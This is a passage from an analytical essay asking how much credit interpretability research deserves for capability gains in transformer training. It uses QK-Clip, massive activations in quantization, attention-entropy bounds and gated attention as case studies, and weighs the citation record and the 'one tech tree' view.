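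This resembles activation patching, since the researchers changed one internal quantity to see what followed. But a circuit researcher would look at the model's answers, while Zhai and colleagues tracked the sharpness of the loss, or how strongly it curves around the current weights. Training tends to diverge when sharpness passes a threshold that depends on the optimizer and the learning rate, and only the early change pushed sharpness past it. They still say it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability, which is reasonable because multiplying the logits changes the gradients as well as the entropy.

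Diagnostics and interpretability do largely share a toolkit, but that alone does not earn interpretability research credit for capability gains made with those tools. Doctors and bakers both use thermometers, yet medical research does not deserve credit for better bread. The credit depends on whether engineers would have lacked the tools without interpretability research.

Engineers and interpretability researchers do not seem to have needed each other to start measuring activations. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio studied how activations and gradients change across layers and during training in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), ten years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in public. Wortsman and colleagues cite that paper, though only for its advice on setting the initial weights. Interpretability research also started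 early, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work from 2009 on what individual neurons respond to.

### The same objects

Engineers and interpretability researchers are often interested in the same oddities. In many large language models, a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Interpretability researchers want to know why they occur and what they do. Engineers worry that they complicate quantization, which is running a model with fewer bits per number to save memory and time.

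A simple 8-bit quantization scheme has 127 steps between zero and the largest value it has to represent. If the largest activation is 12.7, each step is 0.1, and a value of 3.14 becomes 3.1. If the largest activation is 12,700, each step is 100, and 3.14 becomes 0. One extreme value can therefore make most of the ordinary ones round to zero.

Chen, Tian and colleagues measured the largest activation in 27 checkpoints from eight families of open models, using the same 5,000 texts for each. The maxima spanned nearly four orders of magnitude. The maximum was 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it, although the second model has fewer parameters. In one family, the maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens of training to 10,240 after 20 trillion. The researchers do not claim to know what causes the differences.

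They divide earlier research on extreme activations into an interpretability line, which studies what these values are, and a quantization line, which tries to remove them or work around them. But two of the five works in the interpretability line are quantization papers. That line begins with *LLM.int8()*, a 2022 paper by Tim Dettmers and colleagues on 8-bit matrix multiplication for transformers. It also includes *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper by Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues that traces large activations to attention heads with nothing useful to add.

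This is good evidence that the groups study the same subject. People who wanted cheaper models discovered things about how networks behave, and a survey published three or four years later classifies those discoveries as interpretability. An analyst who adopted the survey's labels would have to count much practical engineering as interpretability.

The two lines of work still use the same values for different purposes. Under a 2024 definition from the interpretability line, an activation is massive if it is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Qwen2.5-1.5B's maximum of 7,968 does not qualify, because the median for that token is 13.9 and the ratio is about 570. Qwen3-30B-A3B's maximum of 1,512 does qualify. The definition identifies values that are unusual within a token, whereas an engineer choosing an 8-bit scale needs to know the range the arithmetic must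 cover. That range is more than five times as wide for Qwen2.5-1.5B as for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Attention provides an even closer match. The QK circuit that Elhage and colleagues describe is the product of a head's query and key weights, and Zhai and colleagues study the same matrix. They proved that a query's attention entropy cannot fall below a floor that depends on how strongly the matrix can stretch a vector. For T tokens, the floor is

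H_min = log(1 + (T − 1)b) + s·√(T(T − 1))·b / (1 + (T − 1)b), where b = exp(−s·√(T / (T − 1)))

Here s is the matrix's largest stretch multiplied by a similar measure of the size of the inputs. With 1,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is 6.91 nats, and the floor falls quickly:

| s | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.40 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.00004 |

Fairly modest growth in the weights is enough to make collapse possible, though the formula does not imply that it will happen. Controlling the stretch helped in practice. An ordinary image model diverged under seven of eight combinations of training settings, but converged under all eight after the researchers applied their remedy and removed the usual normalisation layers.

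Elhage and colleagues wanted to know which tokens the product of query and key weights matches with which. The formula uses only that matrix's largest singular value, which doesn't answer their question. The matrix also follows directly from the definition of an attention logit, so anyone who studies attention closely is likely to come across it. Its appearance in both studies is a good reason to group them under a broad heading such as research on how transformers work, but it is not evidence that one study contributed to the other.

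### Findings that pass between the groups

If stability researchers had relied on interpretability findings, their papers should cite some of them. Four papers can be used to check this: the K2 report, the papers by Wortsman's and Zhai's groups, and *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), in which Qiu, Wang and colleagues introduced a change to attention.

| Paper | References closest to interpretability | What the paper uses them for |
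|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | None among 92 | |
| Zhai and colleagues | None | |
| Wortsman and colleagues | *LLM.int8()* | An earlier example of measuring an internal quantity as models grow |
| | A study of grokking and optimizers | An earlier report of drifting output scores |
| Qiu and colleagues | Olsson and colleagues on induction heads | Support for giving each head its own gate |
| | A 2024 paper on massive activations | The idea for a measurement |
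| | A 2025 paper on how models handle repeated tokens | Agreement about where large activations arise |

The K2 report's section on QK-Clip cites research on optimizers and on two rival remedies, the soft cap and QK normalisation. Su's own account gives much the same history. Zhai's group cites research on normalisation, initial weights, optimizers and the curvature of the loss.

A citation shows that researchers knew about a paper, but not that they needed it. Qiu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues only once, together with three other papers, for the point that different heads pick up different aspects of a text. By then, their own experiments had shown that separate gates worked better than one shared gate, so they could have deleted the reference without changing the method.

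Counting citations by name is also risky. The gated-attention paper cites one of the other three papers, on a method for pruning vision-language models, as "Wang et al., 2023". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the same citation for research on circuits. Vocabulary is no more reliable, since Wortsman and colleagues write that "a mechanistic explanation exists" for the shrinking gradients in their large models but mean a calculation of how the last normalising layer rescales gradients.

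Missing citations are also weak evidence, because engineers may pick up an idea from a colleague or an article they read years earlier. Still, if QK-Clip had depended heavily on circuit research, it would be odd for neither the report nor Su to mention that research.

### Gated attention

Of the four papers, the one on gated attention comes closest to what the toolkit argument needs. After a head has averaged the values, the model multiplies each entry of the result by a number between 0 and 1:

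gated output = head output × sigmoid(x · W)

Here x is the vector that enters the attention layer for the current token, W is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate near zero removes the head's contribution for that token.

Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared some 30 variants. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the best gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, a larger improvement than adding a similar number of parameters elsewhere. Gates also removed most of the loss spikes from a smaller model's training on 3.5 trillion tokens. In another comparison, a model without gates diverged at a high learning rate, while one of the same size with gates trained well.

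Gates reduced attention sinks in the 15-billion-parameter model, cutting the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 per cent to 4.8 per cent. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. The researchers say that earlier work on massive activations inspired them to measure this. So an aggregate activation statistic did pass from interpretability research, as the survey defines it, into a paper whose method makes large models easier to train.

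However, the measurement came too late to have caused the gain. The paper starts from the long history of gates in other networks and from a puzzling result in an earlier design, where a gate meant to choose between sub-networks still helped when there was only one. The researchers then tried gates in five positions, found the best one, and looked at sinks and large activations to explain why it worked. They also took the measurement from trained models, so it was not a stability diagnostic.

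Knowledge of sinks did suggest one further experiment. Because the gated model had no sinks, the researchers tested how well it performed when extended to longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 58.8 on a standard benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the model without gates. Research on sinks deserves some credit for this discovery, but the gated model would have had the advantage even if nobody had tested for it.

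The explanation for the improved stability is also incomplete. The researchers suspected that smaller activations help because low-precision arithmetic handles them better. But when they clipped the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at 300 or 100, training still had trouble converging at the high learning rate. Large activations were therefore not the whole problem, even though the maximum fell as stability improved.

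Some of the findings are useful to interpretability researchers. Gating the values instead of the head's output reduced the largest activations to 125, nearly as much as the best gate did, but the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention. Sinks can therefore exist without massive activations, which earlier research had closely associated with them. That engineers trying to build better models discovered this supports the toolkit argument's view that the two groups learn from each other. But learning from the engineers' work does not make interpretability researchers responsible for the engineers' capability gain.

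How much credit interpretability should get for gated attention depends partly on how an analyst classifies one older paper, *Quantizable Transformers*. Qiu and colleagues name it as the most closely related work because it had already shown that gates reduce extreme attention and outlying activations in smaller models. The survey of maximum activations places it in the interpretability line, although its title and main purpose concern quantization. An analyst who follows the survey can say that interpretability research anticipated gated attention, while one who goes by the paper's purpose will see one engineering project following another. Under either classification, "most closely related" does not mean that the older paper gave the Qwen researchers the idea.

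Such connections are easy to lose as later researchers build on a method. In *Knocking-Heads Attention*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy for loss spikes in which all the heads in a layer share an extra set of weights. They discuss gated attention and QK-Clip together as earlier remedies. In their summary, they mention that gates avoid massive activations, but not the research that first described these activations. An analyst who traced the history back only one step would credit only engineers.

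### One tech tree

The broadest version of the argument is that the two kinds of research are not separate at all. A commenter in a 2023 online discussion called alignment and capability research "all one tech tree", a reference to the charts in strategy games that show which technologies unlock others. Hobbhahn and Chan's prediction that interpretability tools would speed up capability work is consistent with this view.

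*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, offers more specific support. It lists improving how models train and run among the field's goals, and mentions "improved network design" as a possible use of understanding a network. Researchers who hope for these benefits cannot reasonably deny responsibility for the capability gains if they succeed. Some of those gains would be intended, so they would not be spillover in the strict sense.

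The review only partly supports the toolkit argument, though. It lists monitoring as a goal, but for detecting signs of dangerous cognition in a model, not signs that a training run is about to fail. Its closest goal to watching a run is predicting when a model will learn a particular ability. It also limits mechanistic interpretability to research on the mechanisms behind generalisation. K2's monitor therefore serves one of the field's goals by means other than mechanistic interpretability. As with Alice's and Bob's repairs to the image classifier, a shared goal does not entitle either group to credit for the other's work.

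Taken literally, the tech-tree view makes a tally of spillover pointless, because with only one category, gains have nowhere to spill over. It is more useful as a reminder to check which technologies depend on which. H3 has a documented link to induction heads, while QK-Clip has documented links to Muon, the soft cap and QK normalisation, but none to circuits. Following such links is a way to estimate α, the share of a diagnostic's contribution that goes back to interpretability research. The public record suggests α is close to zero for K2's monitor. For gated attention, the equivalent share is probably somewhat higher, mainly because of the test on longer texts, and higher still if *Quantizable Transformers* counts as interpretability and influenced the design.

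A shared toolkit is a good reason to count both groups' gains in one kind of decision. Suppose an interpretability team has written software that reads activations much faster than existing tools, and must decide whether to release it. Training engineers would use it too, and any improvement in their models that depended on the software would be a consequence of the release. The team should count that improvement even if the engineers never looked at a feature or circuit. For the same reason, it should count whatever safety researchers would achieve with the software.
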